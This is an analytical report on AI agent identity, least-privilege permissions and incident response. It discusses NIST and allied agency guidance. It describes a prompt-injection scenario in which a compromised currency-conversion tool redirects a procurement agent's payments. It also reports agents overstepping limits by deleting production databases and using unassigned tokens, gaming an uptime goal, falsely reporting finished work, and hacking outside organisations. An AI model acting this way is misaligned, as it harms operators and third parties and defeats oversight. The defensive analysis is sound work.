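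According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), even a tightly limited agent may exploit a software flaw or pick up orphaned credentials, which are keys and passwords that nobody looks after any more. So an agent may be able to do more than anyone has given it permission to do.

An agent also tends to end up with more permissions than its operator intended. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because this is quick and the job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it adds write access, grants more than it intended, and seldom reviews the role again. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, nearly three quarters of respondents agreed that agents often receive more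 access than necessary. The survey measured opinion rather than actual permissions, but the result is consistent with Microsoft's account.

### The confused deputy

People were misusing the permissions of trusted programs long before language models existed. The standard example is in *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper in which Hardy tells "a nearly true story" of an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

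Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, SYSX, where Tymshare had given it special permission to write. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

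The customer had no right to access that file. But the operating system checked only the compiler's rights, and the compiler had no way to indicate that it was writing this file for the customer and the statistics for Tymshare. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters" and can't keep their authority separate.

He finds problems with the obvious fixes. The compiler could block all output to SYSX, but some people had a legitimate reason to send output there. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code had been correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone added the licence. Tymshare then let programs select which of two authorities to use, but some programs needed more than two.

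Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises whoever holds it to use that file. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file, but he couldn't give it one for the billing file because he wouldn't have one.

An always-on agent is in the same position as the compiler. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies give the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Running the whole request with the insider's permissions would protect the logs, but it would presumably also block the patch, since installing patches requires access that ordinary staff lack. The agent has to apply its own permissions to the patch and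 the insider's to the log cleanup.

Unlike a language model, the compiler did exactly what its programmers had written, so they could find the place where it used the wrong authority. A model chooses what to do at each step, so text that leads it to delete the logs might also lead it to use its own authority for the deletion. Capabilities therefore help most when ordinary software, not the model, decides which ones to grant for a task.

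### The procurement agent

The six agencies describe a more damaging hypothetical case, in which an organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

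The agencies don't specify the tool, but it could be a currency converter, which few organizations would closely guard because it holds neither money nor secrets. The agent adds the converter's output to the same context as its instructions. The converter could return the price of an invoice in euros, followed by a sentence saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the invoice is ready for immediate payment to the new account. If the model follows that sentence, the agent sends a payment request with its own token.

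The payment system confirms that the token is valid and that the procurement agent may approve payments. The log then records that the procurement agent approved an invoice at 10:42, an entry like any other. An auditor looking for suspicious logins finds none. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may also find nothing, because this agent normally approves payments. To discover the fraud from records, the auditor would need the converter's output from 10:42, which a payment log doesn't contain.

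The attacker might not need the model. If the agent keeps its token in a file that the compromised tool can read, he can copy the token and contact the payment system himself, and the log entry would look much the same.

A stricter review at launch would have prevented part of this, because an agent that compares quotes and pays invoices doesn't need permission to rewrite signed contracts. Narrowing its permissions can't remove the risk of a false payment, though, because it must still be able to pay invoices.

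### Permissions checked once

In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its permissions, and grants broad access when the system starts. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use functions that change customers' accounts, even though each use should require a new check. The agent is poorly isolated from those that handle billing and refunds, which lets the attacker move on to them, read unauthorised data and manipulate payments.

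Programs store authorisation decisions to save time. For example, a program might check with an access-control service at start-up whether it may use account functions, store the "allow", and not check again. This does little harm in a script that finishes in two minutes, because little can change in that time. An always-on agent may run for months, so it could still use an "allow" from March to open accounts in September, after the organisation has withdrawn the permission.

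Checking more often doesn't help if the check is too general. The support agent is allowed to change accounts, so a check of that permission alone will pass every time. A better check would also cover the ticket and the customer, so that a ticket from Ms Adams can't lead to a change in Mr Brown's account. It still wouldn't stop the agent from making the wrong change to Ms Adams's account. The agencies recommend central decision points that approve or deny each action. This presumably slows every step a little, and if the central service fails, the agents that depend on it have to stop or go ahead unchecked.

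A reader commenting on NIST's August post noted that such checks can miss when the work as a whole drifts from what someone originally authorised. This can happen even when every identity is known and each individual authorisation is valid, because an agent can switch tools, pass work to another agent or find a different route to the same goal.

### Accounts for people and keys for programs

Most identity systems serve employees and fixed programs. An employee has an account for the years she works there. A fixed program has a key and makes the same calls every night. An agent chooses its own steps, as an employee does, but it may run in many copies and exist for only a few minutes.

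The quickest way to get an agent working is to let it use a person's account. NIST reports that people now commonly give agents their personal and work passwords. Running an agent on one's own computer and user account has much the same effect. The agent can reach everything its user can, and its actions appear in the logs as the user's. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't later deny it. If Alice's agent shares a patient's health record, neither she nor the hospital can prove whether Alice or the agent did it.

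Companies can give their own agents separate accounts, but an online shop has little control over the agents its customers use. If a customer has given an agent her password, the shop may struggle to tell the agent from her. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases.

Another shortcut is to give the agent a permanent API key, a string of characters that lets a program use an online service. The key shows only that the caller has it, not who the caller is. According to NIST, keys often give broad access to the service and are stored unprotected in configuration files, logs and markdown files. OpenClaw keeps its instructions in markdown, a plain-text format, so an agent that saves a key in its notes may expose the key to the model every time it reads them. When five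 agents share one key, the service can't tell which of them made a call, and an administrator who cancels the key to stop one agent stops all five.

Sub-agents make this worse. The school agent might start one to search a term calendar and shut it down two minutes later. Nobody will open an account by hand for such a brief task, so the easy option is to give the sub-agent the parent agent's token. It then has access to the whole mailbox when it needs only one calendar. The six agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing any agent or key that isn't in it. Software would have to register sub-agents that run for only two minutes.

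A sub-agent may also delegate work. A delegation chain is the sequence of people, agents and sub-agents through which authority for an action passes. Suppose a purchasing manager gives a task to the procurement agent. The procurement agent has a search agent look for an old contract, and the search agent has a translation agent read it. The file server that holds the contract then gets a request from the translation agent and must either release the file or refuse. OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one application limited access to another, can handle one party acting for another. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, an industry group's summary of a vendor's article, argues that this doesn't fully settle what happens when agent A delegates to B and B calls C.

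A sound rule is that authority may shrink along the chain but never grow. If *P*₀ is the set of things the manager may do, and *G*ₖ is what link *k* − 1 chooses to pass on, then link *k* should have

*P*ₖ = *P*ₖ₋₁ ∩ *G*ₖ,

which means only those permissions that the previous link both had and passed on. If the manager may read contracts up to the value of €50,000, the translation agent may not open a larger one on her behalf. The trouble starts when each agent also has standing permissions of its own. A translation agent that serves the whole company may be able to read every contract, in which case the manager can get at a file she has no right to see simply by having it translated. The translation agent has become a confused deputy.

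To apply the rule, the file server needs a reliable record of the whole chain. A specification called Transaction Tokens aims to carry this information along. The agencies would let agents delegate without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and a recorded history. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) still counted delegated authority among the complex long-term questions for highly autonomous agents.

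### A token for one payment

A new token for each purchase could replace the procurement agent's broad, lasting access. An identity system might issue a token that identifies the agent, the manager it is acting for, and the payment system as the only place that may accept the token. The token could allow a payment of up to €4,000 for invoice 318 from a named supplier, to the bank account already on file, and expire after ten minutes. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, lets a program request permissions this detailed, whereas ordinary OAuth scopes are usually broad categories such as "payments".

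The identity system can also bind each token to a secret key that never leaves the agent's runtime, so that a stolen token is useless. The runtime signs each request with that key, and the payment system rejects a token that arrives without the matching signature. Demonstrating Proof of Possession is one protocol that does this.

The table applies both designs to the compromised currency converter.

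| What the attacker tries | Broad access since launch | Token for one payment |
|---|---|---|
| Have the agent pay a new bank account | Succeeds | Fails, because the token names the account |
| Have the agent change a contract | Succeeds | Fails, because only the payment system accepts the token |
| Copy the token and use it next week | Succeeds | Fails, because the token has expired |
| Copy the token and use it at once | Succeeds | Fails if the token is bound to the agent's key |
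| Inflate invoice 318 to just under €4,000 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Have the agent obtain a token for a false invoice | Unnecessary | Depends on who approves tokens |

The log also improves. The 10:42 entry now includes the invoice and the manager, so an auditor can compare it with the purchase order.

The last row matters most because if the model can get a token for any invoice it describes, the attacker only has to add one step to his text. The system that issues tokens therefore needs information the agent can't alter, such as a purchase order that someone else entered and a supplier list that the agent can't edit. Limits can apply to an agent or to a single task. Forkast's *What is agent identity* describes a company that registers a procurement agent with its own cryptographic identity, the procurement director as its human owner, and a defined scope that includes reading suppliers'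 proposals. This is much better than a borrowed account, but the agent's scope has to cover every purchase it will ever handle, so it is broader than a token issued for one purchase.

Such tokens suit procurement because a purchase has a number, a price and a payee before payment. A general assistant's tasks, such as finding the receipt for the father's iPad, often have no comparable details set in advance.

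### NIST's work on agent identity

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions may be unpredictable when it goes into service. Their concept paper for NIST, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The project would produce a practice guide with worked examples that NIST's laboratories build from commercial products, though NIST can't compel companies to follow it.

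Another of the paper's questions is about data that an agent combines. An employee may be allowed to read the travel calendar, the meeting-room bookings and the list of outside lawyers, each harmless alone, but an agent that summarises all three might reveal that the company is about to buy a competitor. Access control normally checks permission for one source at a time, so it has no obvious point at which to check the summary.

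Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people, to link each agent to the user it acts for, and to record where its prompts and input data came from. That record would help the auditor in the procurement case by connecting the payment to the currency converter. Of their candidate standards, SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, SCIM creates and removes identities across systems, and OAuth issues the tokens. OAuth is also the main method of authorisation in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools.

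The project begins with agents inside organisations, where someone controls both the agent and the systems it uses. This is a sensible place to start, but it postpones the harder case of outside agents from untrusted sources, such as those that customers send to an online shop.

The August post draws on the comments NIST received. Its main principle is that an agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. NIST also wants credentials to last only as long as the agent needs them, and authority to narrow as one agent delegates to another. It considers the standards incomplete, but says organisations can already issue short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a single permitted recipient. It also considers relying too much on human approval a bad habit.

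On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens. They advise government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). On 27 October, Booth (2026) and three colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in the series that began in August. NIST had said the post would discuss the identity and authorisation principles that durable agent design requires. It moves the series from bad habits to the design of the identity system.

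Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing AI agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Whether agents only inherit old risks

Much of this trouble comes from permissions that were too broad before anyone installed an agent. Some security professionals conclude that agents add nothing new. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, puts the claim in her title and holds that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

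1. An agent can affect only what its access allows it to reach.
2. It gets that access from existing accounts and permissions, many of which were too broad already.
3. Anyone with the same access could already have done whatever the agent does with it.
4. So the agent creates no new risk, though it may bring an old one to light sooner.
5. Identity management already has remedies for excessive access, so organisations should apply those.

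Centric Consulting's *AI agents aren’t creating security problems, they’re revealing them* supplies evidence for the second step. Companies copy permissions from one employee to the next, people change jobs without losing their old access, and staff share files "temporarily" and never review them. These mistakes used to stay hidden because finding the files took effort. A salary spreadsheet might sit unnoticed for six years in a shared folder with the wrong permissions, until an employee asks an AI assistant what managers earn and gets the answer in a second. IT Brief New Zealand quotes a similar view from Singh, the head of the security company Mimecast, who regards AI as an extension of the existing threat from users and recommends stricter identity management. Consultancies and security companies sell this remedy, but it may still be a good one.

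But the second step isn't always true. The procurement agent could reach email, contracts and payments together. Many companies divide those powers among several employees so that no one person can both change a contract and pay out on it. An agent that receives all of them has a combination of access that nobody had before, and that combination didn't come from an old account. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 79% of respondents agreed that agents introduce new access pathways.

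The move from the third step to the fourth is the weakest point. Suppose an account permits a set of actions *A*, and each action *a* has a probability *p*(*a*) of happening and does harm *h*(*a*). The expected harm is

Σ *p*(*a*) · *h*(*a*), summed over all *a* in *A*.

Giving an agent an existing account doesn't change which actions the account permits, but it can change how likely each action is. An employee who can delete the company's code will almost certainly never do it, and a backup script with the same permission contains no command to delete anything. An agent chooses its steps as it works and may use any permission it holds to reach its goal, so excess access that was nearly harmless for a script can be dangerous for an agent. NIST warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and delete entire datasets or codebases.

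Reading text from outside also makes an agent's account more likely to be misused. An attacker usually has to steal a script's key or find a flaw in its code to misuse its account, but with an agent he may only have to send an email. Defenders of the inherited-risk view can fairly reply that people follow false instructions too, and that criminals were sending fake invoices to accounts departments long before agents existed, so an agent differs from a clerk only in degree. But an attacker can reuse one successful text against every company that has the same agent, and resetting passwords afterwards doesn't help because the attack didn't rely on a stolen password.

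Those who see only inherited risk are right that the first step is to narrow permissions. Narrower permissions would have prevented much of the damage in both of the agencies' scenarios, whatever the model did, and the salary spreadsheet needs fixing even in a company without agents. But their critics are right that an organisation can't simply give an agent the permissions of an employee who does the same job, however well chosen those permissions are. A purchasing clerk may safely have authority to pay €50,000 if she telephones the supplier whenever its bank details change. An agent in her place should have a lower limit, or no power to pay a new account until someone has made that call.

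## Harmful actions that nobody instructed

An agent can do harm without an attacker. For example, the school agent might send the child's medical note to the wrong Mrs Brown because two contacts share a surname. Neither a hostile email nor the parent told it to do this. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an uninstructed action as one that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this voluntary document in October.

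The three agencies call advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI, which Johnson (2026) describes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* as the term the government now prefers. They describe an SI agent as typically a generative model plus software that gives it tools, so that it can take in information and act on its own towards a goal. They do not require it to far outperform people at almost everything, which is what "super intelligence" usually means elsewhere. The school agent more or less fits their description. The agencies write mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to those who deploy them.

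### Control incidents and near-misses

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise a policy, control or security measure. The operator must have imposed the safeguard to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight, but it can be implicit, and nobody outside has to be harmed. The misdirected medical note probably qualifies, because the parent plainly wanted her child's records to go only to people who need them, even if she never wrote that down. A misdirected reminder about gym shoes would break much the same rule but probably wouldn't qualify, because hardly anyone would call it significant.

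The agencies distinguish a control incident, which originates in an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, which happens to a system or to information. Under the US legal definition they cite, a cybersecurity incident jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, violates a law or security policy, or imminently threatens to do either. One event can be both kinds of incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves a machine it should have left alone, may cause only a control incident. The overlap is probably larger than these examples suggest, because the legal definition also covers breaches of acceptable-use rules, and many companies restrict who may spend money.

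In a footnote, the agencies count an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection or from a backdoor deliberately built into the model. This is presumably because the two kinds of action, instructed and uninstructed, call for different investigations. After an injection, an investigator looks for the hostile text, its author and any other agents that may have read it. After an uninstructed action there is no author to find, so the investigator examines the wording of the task, the model and the limits placed on it.

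Nobody can classify an event from the action alone. A log entry that records a medical note going to a stranger looks the same whether or not an attacker instructed the action. Investigators have to find out what the agent had read, and if the cause was a poisoned memory, the hostile email may be months old. An event can also include both instructed and uninstructed actions. For example, an attacker's injected passage might direct an agent to send one file, and the agent might then switch off its activity log, without being told to, because logging slows the transfer.

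A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might try to switch off its activity log and fail only because its account lacks permission. Near-misses can expose a weak control before any harm occurs, but interpreting them takes judgment. If an agent is allowed to connect to only five addresses and tries a sixth several times a day, an administrator could conclude either that the control works or that the agent keeps testing it. The agencies advise organisations to set criteria and severity scores beforehand.

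| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The school agent sends the medical note to the wrong person by mistake | Yes, if significant | Yes |
| The school agent sends the note to a thief because of a hostile email | No | Yes |
| A thief reads the mailbox with the agent's stolen token | No | Yes |
| An agent places a large order outside its task | Yes | Only if it breaks a law or a relevant policy |
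| An agent tries to switch off its log and lacks permission | Near-miss | Possibly, as an imminent threat |

"Loss of control" is more serious than a control incident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A control incident may last only seconds, and staff may be able to stop the agent throughout.

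### Three causes

An agent that misreads an instruction pursues a goal its operator didn't have. For example, a parent who writes "clear out last year's school emails" may want them archived, and an agent that deletes them may delete a vaccination record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners regard misread intent as a common risk when a task is ambiguous or poorly defined. Clearer wording helps, and so does having the agent ask the parent what she meant, but an always-on agent may be working while she is asleep and can't answer.

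An agent can also meet the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. If the parent judges the agent by how few unread messages remain, it can mark them all as read. The agent has read her measure correctly, but the measure left out what she cared about, and any better measure she chooses will also leave something out.

Finally, an agent may understand both the goal and its purpose but overstep its limits to finish the task. It may treat an obstacle, such as a refused login, as a problem to solve instead of a boundary. In 2026, models under test at several AI companies acted on outside organisations' systems without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the company's most severe case to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", where "misaligned"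 means contrary to what the developers wanted. OpenAI had at first understood the case mainly as a security issue. Clearer goals don't help much against overstepping, because the agent already understands the goal, so the limits have to hold whatever the model does.

These causes can be difficult to tell apart afterwards. The six agencies warn in their May guidance that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid constraint, or behave differently when it appears to be under evaluation. An agent's own explanation is therefore weak evidence of the cause.

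### The uptime agent and the patching agent

As an example of specification gaming, the six agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. Suppose each monthly update takes a server down for five minutes, or one hour a year in total. The server then runs 99.989% of the time. Blocking the updates raises this to 100% but leaves a year's worth of known flaws open to attackers, which the uptime figure doesn't measure.

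Blocking updates counts as uninstructed under the definition because the operator never told the agent to do it, even though it follows from the operator's goal. Almost everything an agent does serves some goal that a person set, so if setting a goal counted as instructing every action that serves it, hardly any action would be uninstructed.

It is less clear whether blocking the updates is a control incident. Updates are a security measure, but the operator installs them to keep attackers out, not to define the agent's task or supervise it. The case qualifies only if there is an implicit rule that keeping a server running doesn't include changing its security settings. Most administrators would probably agree that there is such a rule. The action must also be significant. Postponing an update until Sunday is ordinary practice, but an always-on agent could postpone it by one day, every day,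 for a year, without any single decision looking significant.

By contrast, the patching agent's deletion of the firewall logs counts as instructed under the October definition. The six agencies call the insider who asked for the deletion malicious, so an adversarial source directed the action. The event is therefore a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, even though the agent destroyed records that people use for oversight.

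The answer depends on the insider's motive. An office manager might make the same request because she believes that old logs slow computers down. She is neither an adversary nor the agent's operator, so the definition, read literally, makes the deletion uninstructed even though she explicitly asked for it. The press release from NSA (2026) defines control incidents more simply, as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". By that test, the deletion would not be a control incident, because she intended it.

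If nobody mentions the logs and the agent deletes them to make room for the patch on a full disk, the deletion counts under either wording. The agent has the same permission and deletes the same logs in all three versions, and an account without write access to the logs would have prevented the deletion each time.

### Accidents at work

The best-documented workplace accidents involve coding agents. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent could write to the live database, and Lemkin had told it to change nothing without his permission. It deleted the data anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore them. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones. Few disputed that the accident happened because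 the agent had permission to delete the data and Lemkin's ban existed only as text in the conversation.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage of a customer-facing service at Amazon Web Services the previous December. According to the report, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon disputed this account of the cause, attributing the outage to user error rather than AI error. It argued that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also said the outage affected only one cost-reporting service in one region.

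The third accident happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. The agent ran into a credential problem and, while trying to fix it, came across a file unrelated to its task that contained an API token for PocketOS's cloud provider. With that token it deleted a storage volume. The volume held the production database, and PocketOS kept its backups close by.

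This is a nearly pure case of overstepping. The agent had a legitimate task and a real obstacle, and it used a token that nobody had given it for that purpose. As with the password in the parent's old email, the token worked, and the cloud provider couldn't tell that the agent wasn't supposed to use it.

Brinsa objects to calling such agents "rogue", because the word describes an alarming event without explaining how the system acquired the power to cause it. Amazon makes much the same point in its reply, though it sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the role's permissions instead of the tool. Both arguments, like the view that agents only inherit old risks, give too little weight to the agent's behavior. Broad permissions made the damage possible, but an engineer with the same role might have tried a smaller repair before deleting a whole environment.

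People had started each of the three agents for a particular job, so these accidents are only indirect evidence about agents that run all the time. The accidents became known because the damage was dramatic. Nobody has counted the similar jobs that ended without trouble, so the accidents don't show how often such jobs go wrong.

### Two weeks with persistent agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied persistent OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory setting. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, files, a command line and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, some making ordinary requests and others trying to make the agents fail. The team wrote up eleven cases.

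In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret that she had sent by email, and later to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its whole local email setup, and its owner lost a working email connection. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. In another case, two agents relayed messages to each other for more than a week. Agents also turned short requests into background processes with no end point, which a chat assistant could hardly do.

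In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. For an always-on agent, these false reports may matter more than any single deletion, because the report is often all the owner sees. If the school agent records that it sent an alert, but the alert failed, the parent has no reason to check, and neither does the agent at its next heartbeat.

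The study was exploratory and reports no failure rates. The researchers were looking for problems, so it is unsurprising that they found many. Many of the cases began with someone misleading the agent or asking for something they had no right to, which makes them closer to hijacking than to uninstructed action. The email reset is harder to classify, because a stranger asked the agent to make one message disappear and the agent did far more than that.

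### Prepare, detect, respond, recover, report

NIST, NSA and CISA divide their ten practices into five stages. To prepare, an organisation gives its agents only the access they need and tells them exactly what the task includes and excludes. It routes their network traffic through a monitored gateway and, if possible, limits it to a fixed list of addresses. It discards infrastructure after one use and restricts how agents could communicate with each other or leave something running. It also builds and rehearses a way to stop an agent quickly.

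The agencies advise organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Security planners normally expect this behaviour from intruders rather than from their employer's own software. The PocketOS token was one such misconfiguration, and a planner who followed the advice would have searched the staging files for keys before giving an agent access.

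To detect an incident, the organisation monitors for unexpected activity and also tests and protects the monitoring systems. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems for this. However, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

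In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, Hale (2026) summarises the response stage as collecting, retaining and analysing evidence and then shutting down the undesired activity. If responders follow that order strictly, an agent that is deleting a database does more damage while they collect evidence. But stopping a short-lived sub-agent first may destroy the only copy of what it had read. An organisation avoids this choice if it records activity continuously and keeps the records where the agent can't reach them.

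Recovery means verifying and strengthening the containment before any agent resumes work. At PocketOS, restoring the database would not have been enough, because an agent that still had the token could have deleted the database again. An always-on agent needs extra care at this stage because its next heartbeat may start it again within half an hour, and its notes may lead it back to the same task. According to Johnson, the agencies also want senior executives to hear about the risks and then help decide whether to pause or restart a project.

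The practices in the reporting stage are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Like the rest of the document, they are voluntary.

### Help for affected outsiders

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Nearly all of the advice in the NIST document is for whoever runs the agent, though the practice on coordination does address victims, and the document also advises organisations to open channels for outsiders to report incidents and send information. A company harmed by an agent didn't choose it, can't stop it and doesn't have its logs.

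Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reports that after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, the company asked OpenAI for the agents' complete activity records and $100 million worth of computing. By 27 July, OpenAI had agreed to neither. The request for computing looks like compensation, and people can reasonably disagree about the amount. But without the activity records, a victim has to work out from its own records what the agents read, copied or changed.

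Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), quoting Reuters, reports that by early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. An alert is very useful to an organisation that had noticed nothing, but it doesn't settle who pays for the investigation. Stan's *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026) found in August that the law was unclear on this.

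The difference between a control incident and an attack is also of little use to the victim. Both are break-ins to the victim, which has to close the security gap, check its data and perhaps warn its customers before it knows which one occurred. It can learn only from the operator's records whether someone directed the agent and whether that person is likely to try again.

A defender of the agencies could reply that they wrote for the AI industry and that one document can't cover everything. NIST also has related work under way, and its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the remaining tasks. Those groups don't include a company whose only involvement is owning the server an agent broke into.

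In the meantime, potential victims can prepare themselves. One question in a self-assessment from SANS, a security training organisation, is whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test. Such a plan would state whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers.

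## Speed and spreading failures in networks

The misdirected medical note was a single email, but if the school ran its own agent and let it write to 900 families, the same confusion over surnames could send hundreds of notes to the wrong people before the office opened. Software repeats a mistake quickly, and other systems in a network may act on the result before anyone checks it.

### Actions per second and time to stop

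The damage from a repeated mistake is roughly

*D* = *r* × (*t*ₙ + *t*ₛ) × *h*,

where *r* is the number of wrong actions per second, *t*ₙ is the time until someone notices, *t*ₛ is the further time it takes to stop the agent, and *h* is the average harm per action. At two actions a second and 15 minutes in total, the agent takes 2 × 900 = 1,800 wrong actions. A clerk who makes the same mistake every three minutes makes it five times.

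A language model may need several seconds for each step, so a single agent would seldom reach two actions a second. But twenty copies that each act every ten seconds reach that rate together, and an agent that writes and runs a short script can go much faster. Always-on agents also tend to have a long *t*ₙ. If a mistake starts at two in the morning and someone notices at eight, two actions a second adds up to 43,200 actions.

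An operator can reduce either factor. A limit of one action per minute would cut the 1,800 to 15 even if nobody reacted any faster, though it would slow correct work just as much. The formula is useful when many small harms add up, but it is little help in cases like the Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's storage volume, where the first action did all the damage.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The program was ordinary code with no language model. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, traces the fault back nine years. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

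The program split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the servers. It had once counted the shares bought so far and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete.

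The program made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. The loss averaged about $170,000 a second.

Senior staff saw a large position building up as the market opened. Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the program kept trading, because the firm had no procedure that told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

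Knight also had a chance to catch the fault earlier. Between 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The main risk screen relied on someone watching it, didn't display the limits that person was supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

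The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. At the average rate the positions grew, Knight would have passed the limit in about a second, too fast for a person to react but not for an automatic stop. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. According to an SEC press release (2013), this was the first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets, which requires, among other things, controls that prevent orders from going out once a broker exceeds a preset limit.

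### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025 began when two automatic programs interfered with each other, according to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses.

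One program, the Planner, regularly created a new list of addresses for DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, installed the lists. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in place, but by the time it reached the main directory entry, a faster Enactor had installed a much newer list. The slow Enactor overwrote this with its old list. The faster Enactor then deleted outdated lists, including the one now in use, which left the entry empty. The programs couldn't repair this, so engineers fixed it by hand.

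The check made at the start was out of date by the time the action it was meant to protect took place. The support agent that relies on an "allow" from March has the same weakness, with a delay of months instead of minutes.

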